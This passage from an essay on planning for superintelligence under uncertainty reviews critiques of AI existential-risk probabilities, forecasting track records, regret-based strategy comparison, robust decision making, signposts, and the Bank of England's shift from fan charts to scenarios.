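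A planner needs the probability of catastrophe as well as an arrival date. The earlier threshold for being ready, a 2% yearly chance of arrival, was based on the assumption that superintelligence would always cause a catastrophe if it came before preparations were complete. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is only one in ten, the threshold rises to 20%. Most of the criticism concerns the probability of catastrophe rather than the date.

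### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no good explanation for the probabilities they give to existential risks, such as human extinction. They start from the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, which requires forecasters to be able to explain it to the officials.

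Most risk estimates come from counting outcomes in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for setting premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help either, because there are too few to reveal a trend and they involve today's systems, not the ones people fear.

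A tested theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin farming worldwide. Cotra and others have attempted something similar for AI, with forecasts based on the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than asteroid physics, and it does not cover whether people would lose control of AI.

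Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had months to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a December 2024 survey of researchers with a similar spread. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

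### Can a track record settle it?

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain a number if their earlier forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy doesn't justify this trust when the events are rare. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One reports them exactly. The other otherwise does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

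The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the floor is *ε*, only a share *ε* of the events fall below it, and on those the cautious forecaster's score is worse by *ε*²/3 on average. The average difference over all events is therefore *ε*³/3. Luck makes individual scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly

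$$N \approx \frac{0.1}{(\epsilon^3/3)^2} \approx 10^{12} \quad \text{for } \epsilon = 0.01$$

The test needs a trillion forecasts, more than any forecaster will ever make, because it mixes a few rare events with many common ones. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If the 1% were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be less than a 5% chance that none did. A few hundred rare events would be enough to expose the exaggeration. But they wouldn't show that skill at forecasting coups or epidemics carries over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

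Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons for bias in the other direction but set them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

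Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) leaves unclear what people are doing about the danger. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and governments were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission for that reason. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, but they have no clear equivalent for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

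### Forecasts that the critics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay on AI as Normal Technology in 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a preface, they say that quantitative forecasts are generally good and that their objection applies only to existential risk. Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and considers it extremely valuable.

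They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because these events recur and forecasters can build a track record. They object to AGI forecasts because the definitions that make a question easy to settle also make it uninformative. When they wrote the original essay, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human–machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams. They agreed with the number but thought that exam performance revealed little about whether AI could replace workers.

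Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive fall between the forecasts they accept and the ones they reject. Superintelligence can arrive only once, but forecasters can check partial progress towards it every few months. A forecast date therefore deserves more trust than a p(doom). A date in the next two or three years also deserves more trust than one in the 2040s, which depends on events nobody has started to observe.

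In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it might also concentrate power and leave society with a single point of failure. Even with an accurate probability of catastrophe, a government would not know which effect is larger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argued that restrictions need a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated.

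### Giving a range instead of one number

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might also say 50%, even though that coin could be heavily biased. Philosophers who favour imprecise probabilities think people should express vague beliefs as ranges, perhaps 10% to 90% for the unknown coin.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a related method for policymakers. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three numbers describe what this person knows about the next roll:

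- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one.
- Plausibility, whatever the contrary evidence leaves open, is 4/6, because only two sides certainly don't.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides.

Lohn suggests that experts split 100% between how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. The last figure is the gap between Belief and Plausibility. An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might be 25% certain of extinction and 75% certain of survival. Another might give the same 25% while being 0.1% certain of extinction, 0.3% certain of survival and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Only the first has strong evidence, but both would give a minister the same number.

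Lohn thinks probability handles randomness well and ignorance badly, but it can sometimes handle ignorance too. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, although its path was already fixed and they just didn't know it. The figure was useful because they knew how large their measurement errors were, and further observations soon settled the matter. Forecasters of superintelligence don't know how large their errors are.

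A range of probabilities helps a planner when all of it lies on one side of the planner's threshold for acting. Ord's and Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, about 3.5% and 10% a year, are both above a threshold of 2%. But a threshold of 5% falls between them, so the planner needs either better evidence or a rule for acting without it.

A cautious planner who uses a range of probabilities can also miss a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga showed this in 2010 with a pair of bets, and the same can happen with programmes. Suppose one programme gains 15 if superintelligence arrives before 2035 and loses 10 if it doesn't, while another loses 10 if it does and gains 15 if it doesn't. The planner puts the chance of arrival before 2035 at between 10% and 80%, and judges each programme by the least favourable probability in that range. The first then has an expected loss of 7.5 and the second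 a loss of 5, so the planner rejects both, even though funding both would have gained 5 whatever happened. Planners who use ranges should therefore judge their programmes together.

### Kay and King on radical uncertainty

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a broader objection in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They think probabilities suit problems with known possible outcomes and a stable underlying process, such as card games or life insurance, but that in most important decisions people can't even list what might happen. For example, before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there. Kay and King think these numbers obscured the fact that nobody knew. They would rather leaders ask "What is going on here?" and choose a plan that can survive surprises.

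The objection goes back at least to 1937, when the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of matters with no scientific basis for a probability: "We simply do not know" (quoted by Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

Kay and King's argument applies more strongly to the consequences of superintelligence than to its date. Nobody can list everything that a much more intelligent system might do. Arrival dates are easier to list, since superintelligence will arrive either in some year or never. But forecasters don't understand the process that will determine the year, and they disagree widely, as Kay and King would expect.

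### Why planners can't avoid probabilities

A decision about whether to prepare depends on a probability even if nobody states one. A government with a 2% threshold that refuses to pay for readiness acts as though the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 2%. Its officials may never have thought of a number, or may doubt that the measures would work, but the refusal makes sense only if the chance is that low, the measures wouldn't work, or a similar judgement is correct.

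Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a judgement about probability. Most of the measures in their 2025 essay, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help on almost any view of AI. But they also advise governments to promote competition and open releases of AI models, with caution, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. That advice is reasonable only if uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, or far enough away for governments to change course. They may well be right, but someone who disagrees needs to know how unlikely they think that outcome is.

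Stating probabilities as numbers makes such disagreements visible. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable odds, although the general who wrote the report meant "not too good". A percentage would have prevented that misunderstanding, but people given the same number may still disagree about what to do. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

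People can also assume that a probability rests on a more reliable method than it does. Most probabilities people meet, such as the chance of rain or the risk of an operation, come from well-understood procedures. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that the public assumes the same when an AI researcher states a risk. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser's "0.05% chance of going bust" had been a guess, even an honest one. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying how they reached the number.

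### How much does rounding lose?

Some officials accept that they have to judge probabilities but think precise ones are pointless. A leading textbook on intelligence questions whether a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance in anything but conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such precision matters with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which entered a series of US government forecasting tournaments that began in 2011. Participants had given percentages for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers rounded these to coarser scales that match the language of intelligence reports, with seven steps for phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", three for levels of confidence, and two for verbs such as "we judge".

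Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, whichever scoring rule the researchers used. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities or near-term events, and it held for a broad range of forecasters. Education and skill with numbers mattered less than people tend to assume.

Rounding a single forecast from its true probability *p* to *q* worsens its Brier score by (*q* − *p*)² on average. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%. Treating a true 6% as the middle of that band, 12.5%, worsens the score by about 0.004. On a two-step scale, the same 6% becomes 25% and the score worsens by about 0.036, more than eight times as much. Even the smaller error can matter, because a planner who should act once the probability reaches 10% cannot tell from "very unlikely" whether to act.

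The study is evidence against the claim that political events are too complex to forecast with percentages. But it covers questions whose outcomes became known during a tournament, and rounding a forecast loses information only if the forecast contains some. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a forecast of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 contains none.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

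Climate scientists have tried leaving probabilities out. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions during the twenty-first century and declined to say which were more likely. The next year the panel combined a selection of these with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the high figures were. He argued that if the experts did not provide probabilities, users would supply their own. Their guesses could differ considerably. Someone who considered every temperature in the range equally likely would put the chance of more than 5 °C at 18%, while someone who thought the middle most likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at each end, would put it at about 7%.

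Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. Scientists can repeat an experiment and count the results, but society has only one future, and each decision changes the ones that follow. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that invented probabilities would hide this uncertainty behind expert opinion.

Around 2011 researchers produced a new set of pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, led to nearly 5 °C of warming by 2100. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new policies. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters said this was misleading. The pathway generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3 °C of warming.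 Hausfather and Peters wanted scientists to present RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case.

Schneider's prediction therefore came true, and many users supplied a probability that was much too high. This doesn't prove that experts in 2000 could have given accurate probabilities, but a rough label such as "unlikely" would have prevented much of the confusion. Any set of AI scenarios without weights carries the same risk, because readers are likely to treat the most dramatic one as the forecast.

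### How forecasters of AI have done

The most detailed short-term record of AI forecasting comes from a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of that year with what happened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
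| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

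The forecasts were good for benchmarks other than Cybench, but worse for effects on the wider world. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter and social media accounts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group expected only about half of the actual revenue. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, but a single result is weak evidence of how accurate their probabilities were.

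Respondents who expected those machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a planner can't use the survey to decide which group to believe about arrival dates. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about AGI because one thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. If both gave the actual scores the same probability, the scores should not change how much a planner trusts either forecaster. If one had given them 40% and the other 30%, a planner who started with equal trust in both should move only to 57% and 43%.

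The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar when it checked its 2022 tournament against events up to 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI experts had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given, on average, just under a 10% chance that progress would be as fast as it was, and the experts about 25%.

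This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who does trust the estimates of extinction should prefer the superforecasters' much lower ones, because trained forecasters usually beat experts in a subject. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the speed of AI progress, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that events had settled. People's accuracy also had little to do with how likely they thought extinction was, so the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress in mathematics don't show that their extinction estimates are wrong.

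The record supports planning around forecasts a year or two ahead, with some allowance for faster progress than expected. Forecasts of later dates have much weaker support, and estimates of the probability of catastrophe have almost none. Even short-term forecasters can ignore evidence they already have. Mowshowitz complained that many people who moved their forecasts earlier after METR's November 2026 report should have done so months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working.

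### Overconfident officials

Officials who receive these forecasts will mix them with their own judgement, which tends to be too certain. Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials made these estimates at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Members of the public who answered the same surveys online were about equally overconfident.

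The bias was similar whether officials used numbers or words, and whether the question concerned the present or the future. So replacing percentages with phrases would not have removed it, although Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had found in their 2017 experiments that percentages made overconfidence worse. Officials were also especially prone to false positives, including exaggerating threats and predicting changes that never come.

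Correcting these two faults can move the probability of superintelligence in opposite directions. Suppose an official is 90% sure that it won't arrive by 2030. If such statements prove right only 80% of the time, the chance of arrival is 20%, not 10%, and a planner whose threshold for acting is 15% should act. An official who is 90% sure that it *will* arrive by then is probably too certain as well, and a planner should lower that figure.

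It is hard to know how large the correction should be. Friedman's surveys found overconfidence, but they tested quick intuitions, and he cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts too cautious. A government would need to score its own staff's forecasts to find out which way they err. It could start with training, since two minutes of it significantly reduced overconfidence in Friedman's experiment.

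## How do decision-makers plan when they cannot agree on the probabilities?

Suppose a government has trained its staff to judge probabilities better and its advisers still disagree. One gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and another gives it 50%. The minister could average the two figures, but critics who rejected the average would have a reason to reject the plan too. A better approach may be to look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Advisers who disagree about the forecast may still agree on such a plan.

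### Comparing strategies by regret

Decision-makers might choose among three ways to prepare. Emergency measures can be ready quickly but cost a lot to maintain. Slow institution-building, such as training regulators and funding a research field, is cheap and effective if there is time to finish it. Staged preparation starts with a small emergency unit and the first steps towards the institutions, then speeds up if warning signs appear.

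The table gives the total cost of each strategy, including any damage it fails to prevent. Early arrival means within five years, middle means between five and fifteen, and late means after that or never. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Strategy | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 20 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Slow institution-building | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
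| Staged preparation | 35 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. If superintelligence arrives early, emergency measures are best, with a loss of 20. Slow institution-building has a loss of 100, so its regret is 80. Staged preparation is never the best strategy, but its regret is never more than 15. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, a planner chooses the strategy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is staged preparation.

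The advisers can also check whether their disagreement affects the choice. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, and suppose that middle and late arrival are equally likely. The expected costs are then 60 − 40*p* for emergency measures, 15 + 85*p* for slow institution-building and 27.5 + 7.5*p* for staged preparation. Staged preparation is the cheapest when

$$\frac{12.5}{77.5} < p < \frac{32.5}{47.5}$$

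or between about 16% and 68%. The adviser who said 20% and the one who said 50% should therefore choose the same strategy. They don't need to agree about middle and late arrival either. However they divide the remaining probability, staged preparation is cheapest if the chance of early arrival is between about 19% and 57%.

The forecasts by Ord and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution run from about 20% to slightly more than 50%, all inside that range. The comparison is rough because their milestones differ. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues may fall outside the range, because a 35–65% chance before 2028 could easily mean more than 68% within five years. With these costs, someone who accepted a probability that high would choose emergency measures.

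Minimax regret does not use probabilities, which is a weakness when people agree on them. If every adviser gave early arrival only a 5% chance, slow institution-building would have an expected loss of about 19 and staged preparation about 28. A planner using minimax regret would still choose staged preparation, accepting an expected loss about 9 higher to guard against a future that everyone considered unlikely.

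Other rules for choosing without probabilities can give a different answer. One is to pick the strategy that does best in the most futures. That favours slow institution-building, which does best in two of the three, but the count depends on how the planner divides up the future. If the planner split early arrival into "within two years" and "two to five years", with the same results for each strategy in both, emergency measures would tie with institution-building.

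Another rule sets a limit on regret and selects the strategy that stays within it in the most futures. With a limit of 15, staged preparation passes in all three futures. With a limit of 10, it passes in only one, and slow institution-building passes in two. Because the limit can change which strategy is selected, planners should settle on both the rule and its limit before they see the results.

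### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Real planning involves far more uncertainties than three arrival dates. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for such cases. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change, and that the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

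The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of combat. In 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming war with Argentina. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight from an untrustworthy model was worth. Robust decision making answers them by using a model to find out when a plan would fail. It works as follows:

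1. The people involved list their goals, the available strategies and the uncertainties, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
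4. The decision-makers compare the strategies and judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.
5. They revise the strategies, often by adding a response to the conditions that caused failure, and test them again.

Decision-makers can leave probabilities until the fourth step, when they have a much narrower question to argue about. Suppose the analysts found that a plan for a new AI regulator failed mainly when a company automated its research before the regulator had the power to inspect it. The advisers could then debate how likely that sequence was, rather than the arrival of superintelligence in general. They could also change the plan to grant inspection powers first.

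An early RAND study used the method to examine whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both or neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technology would become cheaper. The researchers selected 1,611 futures that matched the economic and energy record from 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

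Two strategies, the tax alone and the tax with subsidies, consistently beat the others. The tax alone did best where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination did best elsewhere. Choosing the combination where the tax alone was better led to fairly small regret, much less than choosing the tax alone where the combination was better. Someone who expected little climate damage could still prefer the tax alone, but would know that the choice depended on that belief.

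The researchers then had a computer search for futures that would overturn this result across the inputs they had not yet examined. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none.

Such a search can cover only what the model contains, which limits its use for AI. The climate researchers could discard any future that failed to match fifty years of history, but superintelligence has no history to match. If nobody thinks to include a way of losing control of an AI system, no run of the model will reveal it. Kay and King's objection that people often can't list what might happen therefore applies to this method as well as to probabilities. Readers may also mistake the share of successful runs for a probability. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 futures has a 90% chance of success only if the futures are equally likely and cover everything that could happen.

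People may also find computer-derived scenarios harder to absorb than an ordinary story. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, interviewed experts about scenarios written by people and scenarios that a computer had derived from model runs. The experts found the scenarios written by people easier to understand and most useful for setting out a problem. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing.

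A government without a model can do a simpler version by hand. RAND developed this method to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners mark every assumption that would make the plan fail if it were false. An AI plan might assume, for example, that companies will tell the government before they deploy a dangerous system. The government could make that more likely by passing a law that requires companies to report, and could train its own testers in case they don't. The planners would also decide in advance what evidence would show that the assumption was failing.

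### Plans that change at a signpost

A signpost is an observable event that people agree in advance to treat as the signal to start or change an action. A plan with signposts covers what to do now, what to watch for, and what to do when a signpost appears.

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes such a plan for managing flooding in London and the Thames estuary. The plan benefits 1.42 million people. Staff check indicators such as the number of homes and the condition of the flood defences every five years, and they update the whole plan every ten. In 2021 they confirmed that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The agency intends to choose an option for the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and have it in place by 2070, but later reviews may change both dates.

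Dutch water planners arrived at a similar approach after new national climate scenarios came out in 2006 and they had to update every plan based on the old ones. They began to ask first how much change a measure could cope with, and only then when that change might happen. An embankment that works until the sea has risen by one metre will still have that limit when new scenarios come out.

The signpost must come before the limit because the next measure takes time to put in place. Suppose a replacement for that embankment takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work must start when it has risen by 70 cm. If it rises by 2 cm a year, work must start at 40 cm.

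For AI, the same calculation gives a much earlier signal. Suppose a government needs two years to set up an inspection scheme and wants it ready before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.4 times in two years, so the government should start when AI can do 15-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, it will double six times, so the government should start when AI can do tasks of two and a half hours, even though the danger would still look remote then.

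Planners who use signposts therefore still need a forecast, but only of how fast things will change while they carry out their measures. A two-year measure requires a short-term forecast, the kind on which AI forecasters have the best record. Signposts are much less useful for founding a research field that takes ten years to build, because a signpost ten years before superintelligence would probably look like ordinary progress.

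A good signpost is also something people can observe often. Floods are rare, so a water manager who watched only flood damage would learn of a rising sea too late. Waiting for a serious AI accident has the same drawback.

The staged strategy in the cost table depends on someone noticing the warning signs. Suppose that missing them would raise its cost in an early arrival from 35 to 90. If early arrival has a 20% chance, and middle and late arrival are equally likely, staged preparation beats slow institution-building only if the chance of missing the signs is below about 27%. If early arrival has a 50% chance, staged preparation beats emergency measures only if the chance of missing the signs is below about 32%. A government that doubts it can read the signs has a good reason to commit to one of the other strategies. Noticing the signs also doesn't ensure adequate preparation. In laboratory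 games about a shared catastrophe, most groups fell short of safety even when they received a precise warning halfway through.

### How scenarios change what people choose

If scenarios lead people towards robust plans, they may be worth using even without probabilities. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, tested this by asking people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and great uncertainty. Everyone explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which described the uncertainty with scenarios for some people and with a forecast for others. The Center for Climate Systems Research's outline of the project, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, contrasts alternative scenarios with best-estimate probabilities.

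The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the group given scenarios significantly more often chose strategies that performed well over the whole range of uncertainty. This was largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to prepare for the early arrival of superintelligence, but whether those choices are better depends on how good the probabilities are. Someone with a reliable forecast that early arrival has a 5% chance would do worse, on average, by concentrating on the worst case. The experiment gave one group scenarios and the other probabilities, so it can't show how people would respond to scenarios with probabilities attached.

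The best evidence from real planners comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran one-day workshops for three American transport bodies that wanted advice on investments such as highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert first judged the investments without any scenario. The experts then split into groups, and each group studied one scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. Afterwards, the experts judged the investments again. They made their final judgements after hearing the results for all the scenarios.

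In the first two workshops, most judgements changed but overall confidence stayed about the same. At a state transport department, experts were highly certain of 46% of their judgements both before and after the workshop. At an ocean port, average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, measured how much flexibility the experts wanted. They could recommend anything from building specific projects, the least flexible option, to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure and choosing the projects later. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%. The share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%, and the share for the most flexible option rose from 7% to 11%, though this last increase could be due to chance.

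These results are weaker than they look. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion among experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The statistical test for the third workshop also treated 351 recommendations as independent, though they came from only 27 people. Half of the recommendations were still for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was too run-down to wait.

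Before these workshops, two experiments with students had reached opposite conclusions about confidence. Phadnis and colleagues describe both:

- In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share on strategic issues they had chosen themselves. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests that they had become less confident.
- In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had psychology students make point forecasts of quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none.

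The difference may come from how familiar the students were with the subject, or from the lack of a control group in Schoemaker's experiment. The two experiments and the workshops give no good reason to expect scenarios to correct officials' overconfidence.

A single scenario had a clearer effect. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall. By analogy, officials who have read only *AI 2027* may favour measures that suit the sudden arrival of superintelligence in a race between two countries, and undervalue measures that would help if it arrived more slowly. Officials who were most certain beforehand would probably change their minds least.

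The wording of a scenario exercise can also affect its results. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025), people assigned extreme values to the forces that might shape the future. Those asked for "plausible" extremes gave much the same values as those asked for "probable" ones, and only those asked for "surprising" extremes went further. This is relevant to Lifland's worry that *AI 2027* contained too few surprises, because a team that asks itself what is plausible may end up describing what it already expects.

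Scenarios are a popular method, but there is little evidence about how well they work. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have tested few of the 23 distinct ways to create them. In the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), Lempert and colleagues at RAND Europe reviewed 52 studies and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that supporters often claim, although several of the reviewers work on scenario methods themselves. The review also cites research in which managers rejected scenarios that described a threat but offered no workable response. A government is therefore more likely to accept a scenario of early superintelligence if it comes with measures that officials could take.

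### The Bank of England drops its fan charts

The Bank of England has published forecasts in several of these forms. For years its quarterly reports used fan charts, which showed the most likely path for inflation and growth surrounded by shaded bands for the probability of other outcomes. A fan chart resembles a published distribution of arrival dates for superintelligence that also marks the most likely year.

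After a period of great economic uncertainty, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review how its forecasts supported decisions and communication. His review was published as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024). MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes him as saying that the Bank's fan charts, which he wanted it to abolish, had "weak conceptual foundations" and that the public paid them little attention.

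According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, Bernanke also wanted the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast. He argued that scenarios would help the public understand the reasons for a policy, the risks to the forecast and how well the policy would hold up if the Bank had misjudged the economy. The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it came out, and MNI reports that the Bank accepted all twelve recommendations.

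The Bank went furthest in April 2026, when its report contained scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, could recall only one precedent, from May 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. Taylor (2026) said in *Central reservations* the reaction had been mostly positive. Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports support from former committee members.

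Taylor also pointed out that a central forecast is a "what if" too, because it assumes a particular path for interest rates and energy prices. The Bank of England had begun to check its past errors in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), another result of Bernanke's review. According to Taylor, the report showed that energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, together with other global events, explained much of the largest error. AI forecasts that assume no government will slow development can go wrong in the same way.

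News coverage soon returned to single figures. TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that in November the Bank of England projected that inflation would peak at 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027. The committee also had to choose a single interest rate, and raised it from 3.75% to 4%. All its members supported a rise, though one wanted a larger increase.

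The Bank's experience suggests that people may ignore a carefully drawn distribution. It doesn't show that the fan charts were useless to specialists or that scenarios lead to better decisions, since nobody tested the two side by side. New inflation figures also come out every month, so the Bank's readers soon learn which scenario the economy is following, while readers of AI scenarios may have to wait years.

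### Official scenarios for AI

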